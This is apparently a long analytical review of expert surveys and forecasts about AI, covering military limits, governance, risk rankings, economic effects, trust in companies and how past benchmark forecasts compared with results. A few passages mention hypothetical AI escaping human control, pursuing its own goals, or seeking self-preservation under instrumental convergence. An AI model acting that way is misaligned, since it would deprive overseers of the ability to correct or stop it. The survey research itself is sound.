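Practitioners welcomed AI in some military roles but firmly rejected it in others. Cyber defence was among the best opportunities for 73% of them, and intelligence analysis for 61%. Their greatest military concern, ranked in the top three by 62%, was that AI would speed up operations faster than human commanders could follow.

They also chose which of several limits they would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm:

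| Proposed limit | Support |
|---|---|
| People must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI must not control nuclear command systems by itself | 89% |
| AI must not start military action that could cause escalation between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No lethal action without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Support for human control was almost unanimous for nuclear weapons but much weaker for other lethal force. This may be because nuclear launch decisions are rare, so keeping people in charge of them has few drawbacks, while a human check on every drone strike could put an army at a disadvantage against a faster enemy.

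In the optional nuclear section, half of the 42 respondents thought the risks of putting current or near-term AI into nuclear command systems outweighed the benefits. They worried mostly about accidents, such as rushed commanders trusting a false warning because it came from a machine. In the full sample, 61% wanted the United States to seek arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10% were opposed.

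Many respondents thought the government was too slow to manage any of this. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Speed of response was the gap in defences that respondents named most often (59%), ahead of legal frameworks (48%).

### Foreign policy experts on governance

In the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey *AI and the Next Global Order*, respondents rated how coherent international AI governance would be in 2035. The scale ran from a separate, competing system in each major country to common, enforced rules that all major countries follow. The median score was 29 out of 100, with higher scores meaning more coherent governance, and more than 80% of respondents gave a score below 50.

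Respondents disagreed more about how many developers would be able to build the most advanced AI. Fifty-four percent leaned towards dozens and 46% towards two or three. Only 10% scored near the middle. Brandt and Segal suggest that the two camps may disagree about whether AI will keep improving mainly through larger and more expensive models.

The majority for wide diffusion depends on the sample's age mix. Only 32% of respondents aged 65 or older expected concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 61% of those aged 35 to 49. If the oldest group made up a fifth of the sample instead of about two fifths, and the other two groups split the rest equally, 52% would expect concentration (0.2 × 32% + 0.4 × 53% + 0.4 × 61%).

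Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, conclude that experts agree governance is failing. Besides the low scores for international rules, they cite the 5% of respondents who expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI. Respondents were clearly pessimistic, but the questions asked about governance in 2035, not today. Few areas of international policy would score well on a scale where 100 requires worldwide enforcement.

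The leading concerns were job losses, democratic decline and companies' power over their regulators, in response to a question about where institutions' failure to keep up was most likely to cause social or political instability. The only other named answer was courts that couldn't deal with harm from AI. Respondents could write in something else, but none of the named answers clearly covered a danger such as an engineered pandemic. The result is much better evidence of how these experts think weak institutions will cause trouble than of how they rank AI's dangers overall.

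Other answers in the survey support their concern about corporate power. Three quarters expected companies, armed groups and other non-state actors to gain leverage over states, and nearly 70% thought AI labs and large technology firms would gain the most.

Other parts of the published summary stretch the answers further:

- It has more than 70% of respondents calling a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. The questionnaire asked what an accident would do to governance *if* one happened within three years. A respondent could expect an accident to bring countries together and still think an accident very unlikely.
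- It has 64% believing that poorer countries can benefit meaningfully only if developers move away from models that need enormous data, energy and computing power. The closest answer on the form was that AI becomes cheap and widely accessible, which could happen without any change in how companies build it.

### How the Delphi worked

Saeri and colleagues started with a catalogue of 1,725 risks from earlier studies, which Peter Slattery, a member of the Delphi team, had sorted into 24 categories with colleagues. The experts then worked through three rounds:

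1. In September 2025, they rated the risks and could explain their ratings.
2. In October, they saw charts of the group's ratings and anonymous comments, and could revise their answers.
3. In November, they saw the second-round results and could revise again.

In the comments on AI that pursues its own goals, for example, one expert thought that by 2030 leading models might be able to complete engineering jobs of 40 to 80 hours, which would allow sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Another replied, in effect, that AI has no goals of its own, so any harm would come from values people had built into the model. The organisers supplied an AI-written summary along with the full comments.

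Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and reading other people's reasons can clear up misunderstandings. But unlike participants in the XPT, the experts never argued directly with one another. The survey also filled in each person's earlier answers automatically, which saved time but made keeping them the easiest option, so stable answers are weak evidence that people reconsidered them.

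To judge severity, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each was over the next five years. "Catastrophic", the highest level, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. An expert might give 5 points to level 1, 10 to level 2, 35 to level 3, 30 to level 4 and 20 to level 5. The severity score is the weighted average:

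0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.5

This expert also gives a 20% chance of catastrophe. Each person did the exercise twice, first assuming that governments and companies add no new protections, then assuming they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

### Which risks came first

Without new protections, these five risks had the highest average severity:

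| Risk | Severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The order means little, because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. The two columns also give different rankings. Averaging the levels treats each step as equally large, even though level 4 covers up to a million deaths and level 3 covers fewer than a hundred. An expert who is certain of level 4 gets the same score as one who gives even odds to levels 3 and 5.

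The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. These estimates far exceed the XPT's for 2030, mainly because the threshold is much lower. Even if each life is valued at only $1 million, a million deaths would be a loss of $1 trillion, ten times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the types of harm at each level may not be equivalent and that experts may have focused on whichever was easiest to picture. For example, a respondent could report a high chance of "catastrophe" because they expected AI-assisted fraud to cost $100 billion, even if they expected no deaths.

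Adding the risks together would also be wrong. If 18 catastrophes were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 85% (1 − 0.9^18). If the same events would cause all of them, that chance could be little higher than the largest single estimate. Nobody asked the experts how the risks were related.

With practical protections, the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12%, and the estimate for competition to 7%. The estimates for environmental harm, unemployment and inequality, and concentration of power stayed above 10%. But each expert had to imagine what the protections would be, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of any particular law.

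Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, which complicates every comparison between the risks. As many as 163 people rated the lack of transparency in AI systems, but only 34 rated environmental harm. As with the summit attendees, people who specialize in a risk may have been worried about it before they studied it.

### How far the experts agreed

The Delphi team set a demanding standard for agreement on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. At least 90% of ratings had to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% had to match it exactly. Experts' vulnerability ratings met the standard in 81% of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable".

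This contrast is stronger than it looks, because the experts agreed more often where fewer ratings counted as agreement. Only two ratings (4 and 5) fall within one point of a median of 5, while three (2, 3 and 4) fall within one point of a median of 3.

The experts generally agreed that users and the wider public were the most vulnerable, and assigned most responsibility to governments, regulators and developers of general-purpose AI. The study set no consensus threshold for severity because it collected probability distributions rather than single ratings. The experts still disagreed widely about how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for dangers with no historical record.

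They were also divided when experts in every specialism could choose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of the panel chose it. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5% on average.

### Comparing the top concerns

| Study | What respondents chose | Leading answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Top three AI threats to US national security | Misuse by adversaries (72%), automated disinformation (51%) |
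| Brandt and Segal | Where lagging institutions will cause instability | Job losses, democratic decline, companies' power over regulators |
| Saeri and colleagues | Up to three greatest concerns through 2030 | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%) |

Deliberate misuse and disinformation rank high in both the IST and Delphi results, although the two groups have very different jobs. Tkeshelashvili also took part in the Delphi, but one person among 272 can't explain the similarity. The CFR respondents and the Delphi panel are both concerned about private power. The CFR option was about companies controlling their regulators, while the Delphi category also covers unequal wealth.

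The percentages are not comparable because the Delphi's 24 categories split votes that a shorter list would have combined. For example, 22.1% chose disinformation and influence, and 21.6% chose a separate category for the loss of a shared sense of reality. A merged category would have received between 22.1% and 43.7%, depending on how many people chose both, and anything above 26.8% would have put it first.

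### What rankings leave out

A ranking of risks doesn't include dates or probabilities. One official might think a major AI-assisted biological attack is 1% likely by 2030 and a disinformation crisis 0.5% likely, while another puts them at 50% and 30%. Both would rank the attack first if they ranked by likelihood, but a minister deciding how much to spend on vaccines would need to know whose estimates to believe.

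Nobody can check a ranking's accuracy later either, because listing a threat doesn't commit anyone to a view of whether it will happen. If terrorists used AI to make a dangerous pathogen in 2028, that wouldn't prove the 72% who listed misuse right. The CFR scales have the same problem, because a governance score of 29 isn't a probability, and no official body will publish a true score in 2035 to compare it with.

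Small changes to the survey questions would have produced forecasts that could be scored. One CFR question asked about a binding treaty on advanced AI, in force by 2035, with verification like that of the international nuclear inspectors. That outcome is clear enough to check, but respondents could answer only in words, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". If CFR had asked for percentages, it could have scored every respondent in 2035. The IST survey asked for percentages and dates, but scoring the answers would require stricter definitions of AI reaching human level "in all domains" and of AI escaping human control.

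Attitude questions show which policies people would support better than forecasts do. Among security practitioners, 96% supported a ban on AI making nuclear launch decisions, which suggests that many officials would accept one. A forecast of nuclear war can't show this. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a similar ban.

### Whose views are missing

Officials outside North America and Europe are almost absent from these studies. The IST survey included nobody based outside the United States. In the CFR survey, roughly seven people, or about 3% of those who gave a location, were in East Asia and the Pacific. Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa, and South and Southeast Asia each had at most two respondents, so hardly anyone from those regions helped judge how poorer countries might benefit from AI. The Delphi panel was more international,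 but 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe and two people were in Africa. Only 12 panelists worked in government.

Their absence could change which risks rank first. The IST survey covered threats to US national security, such as adversaries eroding America's technological lead. An official in Nairobi or Jakarta might worry more about depending on American or Chinese companies for essential services. In the same survey, 54% of practitioners expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, but none of the three studies can show whether Chinese officials agree.

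## Industry, academia and policy compared within the same surveys

Security practitioners and LEAP's experts gave very different dates for AGI, but they answered different questions, so the gap can't show how much a person's job affects their forecast. In four studies, researchers avoided this problem by asking people in different jobs the same questions, on subjects ranging from economic growth to trust in AI companies.

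### Expert types in LEAP

Murphy and colleagues found little sign that LEAP's economists were unusually skeptical about AI progress or its industry staff unusually optimistic, despite both groups' reputations. They compared the forecasts of computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists, pair by pair, on every question in the first three waves where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were significant at the 5% level, meaning a gap that large would appear less than one time in 20 if the two groups held the same views.

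Murphy and colleagues describe the share of significant results, 7.8% (32 of 408 tests), as similar to what chance would produce. Chance alone should produce about 20 (5% of 408). If the tests were independent, chance would produce 32 or more only about 1% of the time, which would point to some real differences.

But the tests are far from independent. Four groups make six pairs, so the 408 comparisons come from 68 forecasts, and many of those are the same people's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for the same outcome. If the economists who joined happen to include a few more people who are enthusiastic about driverless taxis, several comparisons can become significant at once. The expected number of significant results stays at 20, but counts far from 20 become more common. If the tests came in 68 bundles of six, and all six tests in a bundle always gave the same result, the standard deviation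 of the count would rise from 4.4 to 10.8, and 32 would be only about one standard deviation too high. The count is therefore consistent with either no real differences between the groups or a few.

Small groups create a separate problem, because a test can easily miss a real difference between them. The paper acknowledges that its comparisons between expert types have less statistical power than those involving the whole panel. Its measure of the gap between two groups, Cliff's delta, makes it possible to estimate how much they could miss. Pick one person at random from each group. Delta is the chance that the first person gives the higher forecast, minus the chance that the second person does. When two groups of m and n people hold the same views, delta typically strays from zero by about

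√((m + n + 1) ÷ (3 × m × n))

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 57 industry staff and 60 economists among its respondents. For groups of that size the formula gives 0.107, and a gap has to reach about 0.21 to count as significant. The approximate chances of detecting a real gap are as follows:

| True delta | How often a random industry respondent forecasts more than a random economist | Chance of a significant result |
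|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 55% | 15% |
| 0.20 | 60% | 46% |
| 0.29 | 65% | 77% |

The last row matches the gap between experts and the public on work hours assisted by AI. LEAP would probably have detected a difference that large between economists and industry staff, but it would usually have missed one a third as large.

The results for superforecasters suggest that any differences between expert types really are fairly small. There were only about 60 superforecasters, yet they differed significantly from the experts on about 30% of forecasts, nearly four times the rate for pairs of expert types. This comparison had somewhat more statistical power because it used all the experts, but not enough to explain the gap.

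### The missing laboratory staff

People at the leading AI labs are underrepresented in LEAP, making up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents, and they might well expect faster progress than everyone else. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the headline figures to correct for this, but not the tests for differences between groups.

Only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members work for one of the five leading AI companies. If those 20 gave higher forecasts than a random economist 75% of the time (a delta of 0.5) and the other 56 were no different from economists, the delta for the whole industry group would be 20 ÷ 76 × 0.5, or 0.13. A test would miss a difference of that size about three times in four, so the panel's results are compatible with a large difference between economists and staff at the leading companies.

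The expert types also have a lot in common. LEAP classifies people by their current employer, and many of its industry members are prominent researchers. Among members with citation data, the median industry member has 9,100 citations, compared with 7,100 for the computer scientists. The policy group is mostly research staff at organisations such as RAND and Brookings, not serving officials. People who read the same papers and sometimes move between the same institutions could be expected to make similar forecasts. Engineers at ordinary software companies or civil servants who draft regulations might answer differently.

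The Forecasting Research Institute's summaries of the fourth wave, from late 2025, and the eighth, from spring 2026, report results for experts as a single group, so they don't settle whether views differ between industry, academia and policy. In the eighth wave, 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public.

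### Economists and AI specialists on growth and work

The 2026 working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* looks more closely at economists. Its research team contacted 4,866 experts between October 2025 and February 2026, and 147 of them (3%) finished a survey that took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour. After removing people who did not fit the intended groups, the team had 69 economists but only 27 industry professionals and 25 policy professionals to compare them with.

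Because the industry and policy groups were small, most of the analysis combines them as "AI experts". The study can compare economists with AI specialists, but its main results can't show whether company staff differ from think-tank researchers.

Respondents divided 100% among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, similar to LEAP's, for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

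An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, whether or not anyone uses it. The table shows the range of the middle half of each group's answers.

| Group | Chance of slow | Chance of moderate | Chance of rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 17% to 60% | 32% to 65% | 7% to 20% |
| AI experts | 17% to 60% | 30% to 60% | 5% to 20% |
| Superforecasters | 30% to 66% | 30% to 55% | 5% to 15% |
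| Public | 20% to 60% | 30% to 55% | 5% to 25% |

Economists and AI experts gave almost identical ranges of answers. Both groups include people who think slow progress is unlikely and people who think it is the most likely outcome, so knowing someone's group helps little in predicting their answer.

The study measured employment by the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, which was 62.6% in January 2025. These are the median forecasts for the American economy:

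| Outcome | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2025 to 2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Annual growth, 2045 to 2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Participation rate, 2050 | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% | 60% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

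The groups' growth forecasts for the late 2020s are nearly the same when they don't assume a particular rate of AI progress. The widest gap is between economists and AI experts in their forecasts for the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid. Economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year, which would double the economy in 20 years, while AI experts forecast 5.3%, which would double it in a little over 13.

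In the rapid scenario, the AI experts expected faster economic growth than the economists did, but worse outcomes for workers. They expected workers to receive 40% of national income in 2050, compared with the economists' 45% and about 55% in 2025. They also expected higher unemployment (8% rather than 6%) and a lower income for the typical household ($95,000 rather than $100,000).

These differences come from small samples, and the forecasts overlap heavily. The median AI expert's forecast of 5.3% growth is well within the range economists considered plausible, since the median economist gave a 10% chance to growth above 7% in the same scenario.

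### Disagreement about AI or about economics

People who disagree about AI's economic effects may expect different technology, or they may expect the same technology to have different effects. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that most of the disagreement was about the technology. The working paper's analysis points the other way. It splits the variance in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 into four parts:

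| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the effects of AI was more than 50 times as large as disagreement about its progress. Most of the variation came from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts rather than from disagreement among them.

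The scenarios account for so little because economists did not expect rapid progress to change growth very much. If p is the chance of rapid progress and d is the difference it makes to growth, uncertainty about the scenario adds a variance of

p × (1 − p) × d²

Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average, and their forecasts imply that it would add about one percentage point to growth. Uncertainty about which scenario happens therefore contributes a variance of about 0.12, roughly 5% of the total of 2.2. If they had expected rapid progress to add 20 points, the same formula would give 48, far more than all other sources combined. The result therefore describes people who expect AI to have moderate effects. Cunningham's view could still hold for the wider debate, which includes people who expect explosive growth.

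The analysis also combined the slow and moderate scenarios, because respondents had given full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast. Economists disagreed widely about how likely slow progress was, and the analysis therefore counts any effect of that disagreement on growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. The resulting error is probably small, because the median forecasts for slow and moderate progress were only 0.6 percentage points apart (2.0% and 2.6%). A rough calculation suggests that the error could account for about a tenth of the 16.1%.

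The two kinds of disagreement are much harder to separate for 2050, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two people can agree that AI surpasses humans at most tasks in 2030 and still expect very different technology 20 years later. That may be why economists' and AI experts' growth forecasts under the rapid scenario differed by only 0.4 points for the late 2020s but by 1.8 points for the late 2040s. The AI experts may have assumed that AI would keep improving, while the economists may have assumed that the economy would slowly absorb the AI it already had. A survey could test this by also describing AI's abilities in 2045.

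Economists' written reasons support the idea that their caution is mainly about economics. They most often attributed their modest growth forecasts to slow and uneven adoption, comparing AI to electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. But the survey form displayed past growth rates prominently, and according to the paper, respondents may have stayed too close to them.

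### Similar forecasts, different policies

The same respondents said whether the US government should adopt each of six policies. These are the levels of support for five of them:

| Policy | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining grants of up to $25,000 a year for displaced workers | 71.8% | 69.2% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 55.8% |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4% | 34.6% |
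| Tax on heavy use of electricity for AI | 30.5% | 42.3% |
| A federal job at $15 an hour or more for anyone who wants one | 13.7% | 34.6% |

Only the difference on guaranteed jobs is too large to be easily explained by chance, though it is based on just nine or so economists and 18 AI experts. Among the public, 57.1% supported guaranteed jobs.

Differences in forecasts can't explain the economists' opposition to a job guarantee. They expected it to keep more people in the labour force than any of the other policies, yet they liked it least. They presumably objected to its cost or to the kind of work it would create. Knowing what an economist expects from AI is therefore not enough to predict which policies that economist would support.

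### Academics, engineers and safety researchers

A survey by Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked academics, industry professionals and AI safety researchers about catastrophic risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded (10%). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and these are some of the average ratings:

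| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

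Academics and industry respondents gave similar answers, but safety researchers disagreed with both groups. Respondents' answers therefore seem to depend more on what they worked on than on whether they worked for a university or a company.

The table seems to cover only seven safety researchers and 14 industry respondents, because every average for safety researchers is a multiple of 1/7 (1.57 is 11 ÷ 7, for example) and every industry average is a multiple of 1/14. With 14 industry respondents, chance alone would typically shift the gap between industry and academia by about a third of a point, which is more than any gap between those two columns. Safety researchers and academics differ by 1.7 points on whether people overstate the risks, which is too much for chance to explain, even with seven safety researchers.

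A bigger problem is that most of the safety researchers came from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, where Field was also based. About 20 of the people invited to take the survey were Field's LinkedIn contacts. Members of one fellowship are likely to share mentors, reading lists and reasons for applying, so their answers are weak evidence of what safety researchers at Anthropic or in a university department think. The survey also can't separate the effect of working on safety from the effect of belonging to this community.

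Field also asked when humanity should build AGI. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". Industry respondents were more divided. About 36% preferred rapid development, but that is only five of 14 people.

Many respondents knew little about the ideas behind safety researchers' concerns. A third had either never heard of the alignment problem or knew nothing about it beyond the name. For instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI will tend to seek things like self-preservation because they help with almost any final goal, that share was 63% overall and 70% among academics. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of the idea, but this contradicts the paper's table, in which 37% knew at least a little about it. The safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about standard machine learning.

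The least worried respondents tended to know the least about safety concepts, and Field concludes that advocates should begin by explaining those concepts. That may help, but as with the attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, the more knowledgeable respondents may have studied the concepts because they were already worried. An academic might also have considered and rejected the argument for instrumental convergence without learning the term.

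Field sorts opinions into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Answers to different statements tend to follow this split, but many respondents don't fit neatly into either camp. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They may think the danger is real but smaller than people generally claim.

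### Trust in AI companies

The clearest difference between university and company staff comes from a Pew Research Center (2025) survey of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, conducted between August and October 2024. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies' ability to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Chance would almost never produce a gap of 21 percentage points in a sample of that size.

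On this question, university experts were closer to the public than to industry experts. According to eWeek, 60% of university experts and 59% of the public lacked confidence in the companies, compared with 55% of all experts.

That overall figure depends on how many of the experts worked at universities. If everyone in the sample had worked at either a university or a company, about 76% would have to be university staff to produce it:

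0.76 × 60% + 0.24 × 39% = 55%

The true share will differ because some experts work elsewhere, but an even split between the two kinds of employer would give 49.5%, which is too low to support the headline that most AI experts distrust AI companies. Anyone who quotes the views of "AI experts" on this subject should say where those experts work.

Nearly two in five company experts also lacked confidence in the industry. The question covered US companies in general, so some of these experts may have been thinking of their competitors.

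Experts' views also differ by gender, perhaps more than by employer. In the same survey, 63% of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next two decades, compared with 36% of female experts. This 27-point gap is larger than the gap in trust between experts at universities and companies, though the two come from different questions. If men make up a larger share of the experts at companies, some of the difference in trust could be due to gender. Comparing university and company experts of the same gender would show how much.

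### When an employer predicts an opinion

In these studies, knowing a person's employer helps predict whether they trust AI companies but is little help in predicting how fast they think AI will improve. A plausible reason is that researchers in universities, companies and think tanks can see the same published results and use many of the same models, but have very different relationships with the companies that make them. In Walsh's 2017 survey, roboticists and other AI researchers gave similar dates for HLMI, which fits this pattern.

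LEAP's industry members gave forecasts similar to those of the other groups, which suggests that working in the industry isn't enough to explain the very early dates given by company heads. Inside knowledge may explain them. If so, lab staff would probably give early dates too, but LEAP includes too few of them to check.

There is less evidence on regulation. The Pew Research Center reports that experts and the public both worry that government regulation will fall short, but its published breakdown by employer covers confidence in companies, not regulation. People who distrust companies may want stricter rules, or they may distrust the government just as much. The working paper's policies mostly concern jobs and incomes, so support for them is weak evidence about attitudes to safety testing or licensing.

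Even on trust, the figures don't show that changing employer would change anyone's mind. Company staff may know more about the precautions their employers take, or they may be reluctant to criticise their employers. People who distrust AI companies may also choose not to work for them. LEAP could help to separate these explanations because it follows the same people for years. If its surveys regularly included a question about confidence in companies, researchers could check whether panelists who leave a university for a lab were already more trusting or became so after the move.

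## How past forecasts have compared with events

Enough deadlines have passed to check some expert forecasts against events. On tests of AI's abilities, results have mostly come sooner than experts and superforecasters expected, sometimes by decades. Forecasts about household robots and the spread of new technology have more often been too early than too late.

### The 2022 tournament

Participants in the XPT made their forecasts between June and October 2022. By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions, including four about AI performance on tests. MATH contains problems from school competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved.

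| Result | Date | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 2024 | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 2024 | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 2024 | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 tonnes and the median expert 600,000.

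The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. The tournament used different specialists for each subject, so one plausible explanation is that specialists expect faster change in their own field than outsiders do. This would make their forecasts more accurate only when the field moves fast. The AI experts' better results are therefore weak evidence that they understood AI better.

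Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, while a sample of educated members of the public did far worse. Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The questions favoured such formulas, since many concerned rare events or slow-moving figures. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no sign that even the median beat the trend formula.

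### One surprise or several

If an event that someone called 20% likely happens, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong, because such events should happen one time in five. But it is some evidence against the forecast. Suppose a minister trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives an event a 20% chance while the other gives it 60%. If the event happens, the minister should trust the second three times as much as the first, because 60 ÷ 20 = 3. There is still a one-in-four chance that the first is the better guide.

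Repeated errors in one direction are more telling. An unbiased forecaster is sometimes surprised by a high result and sometimes by a low one. Over many questions, the probability they gave to a result at least as good as the actual one should average about 50%. If the XPT figures are probabilities of this kind, the experts averaged 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. With four independent questions, the chance that an unbiased forecaster's average is a or lower (for any a up to 25%) is

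(4a)⁴ ÷ 24

This gives about 4% for the experts and 0.1% for the superforecasters.

But the four questions weren't independent, because better language models raised scores on all of them. If a single cause had produced all four results, they would amount to one surprise, with a chance of about 25% for the experts and 10% for the superforecasters. The actual case lies between full independence and a single cause. The table gives some reason to suspect the experts of bias and more reason to suspect the superforecasters, but treating the four questions as independent overstates the evidence against both groups.

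### Mathematics and code

LEAP's forecasts are newer, and several of them already look far too cautious.

| Question | Asked | Median expert forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | August to September 2025 | 20% likely by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Navier–Stokes problem solved in September 2026, Riemann hypothesis proved in November |
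| Best score on FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 | 2025 | 75% by the end of 2030 | 97.6% on the harder Tier 4, September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | November to December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33%, soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software tasks at 80% success | April to May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026, longer since |

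The Forecasting Research Institute closed the survey that included the Millennium Prize question on 15 September 2025. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September 2026. The forecasting question is still formally open because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits two years after publication before accepting a solution. Clay could accept the first solution from September 2028 and the second from November 2028, in time for the 2030 deadline.

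The solution's early arrival was more surprising than the solution itself. An expert who gave a 20% chance of a solution by the end of 2030, and thought it equally likely in each year until then, would have given the first year only about a 4% chance. If the expert allowed for Clay's waiting period, the solution would have had to be published by the end of 2028, which raises the first-year chance to between 6% and 7%. The second solution is little further evidence against the forecast, because the same advances in AI probably led to both.

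Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts on the panel gave more than 81% for 2040 and another quarter less than 30%. Events favour the higher forecasts, but people who expect rapid progress in everything would also have given high answers.

Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, are like problems a doctoral student might spend several days on. The median expert expected the best AI score on these problems to be 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a central forecast of 90% or more. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, the hardest tier. It would be very unlikely to score below 75% on the easier tiers, so AI has almost certainly beaten the experts' forecast four years early.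 Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model also set a record on Epoch AI's combined index of mathematics tests.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the 2030 coding forecast within weeks, and the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The result is weaker evidence than it looks because, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post, the set had only 15 problems. The best earlier models had each solved one, and three between them, while GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in 20. A lucky high score is also more likely because the benchmark's organisers change the problems regularly and the forecast concerns the best score by any model. The 2030 forecast was still too low, though perhaps by less than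 GPT-5.2's early success suggests.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled people attempt software tasks, and METR takes an average of the successful times. For some tasks it has to use estimates.
2. An AI system tries each task six times.
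3. Analysts fit a curve that relates its success rate to the time people need.
4. They read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

A simple way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

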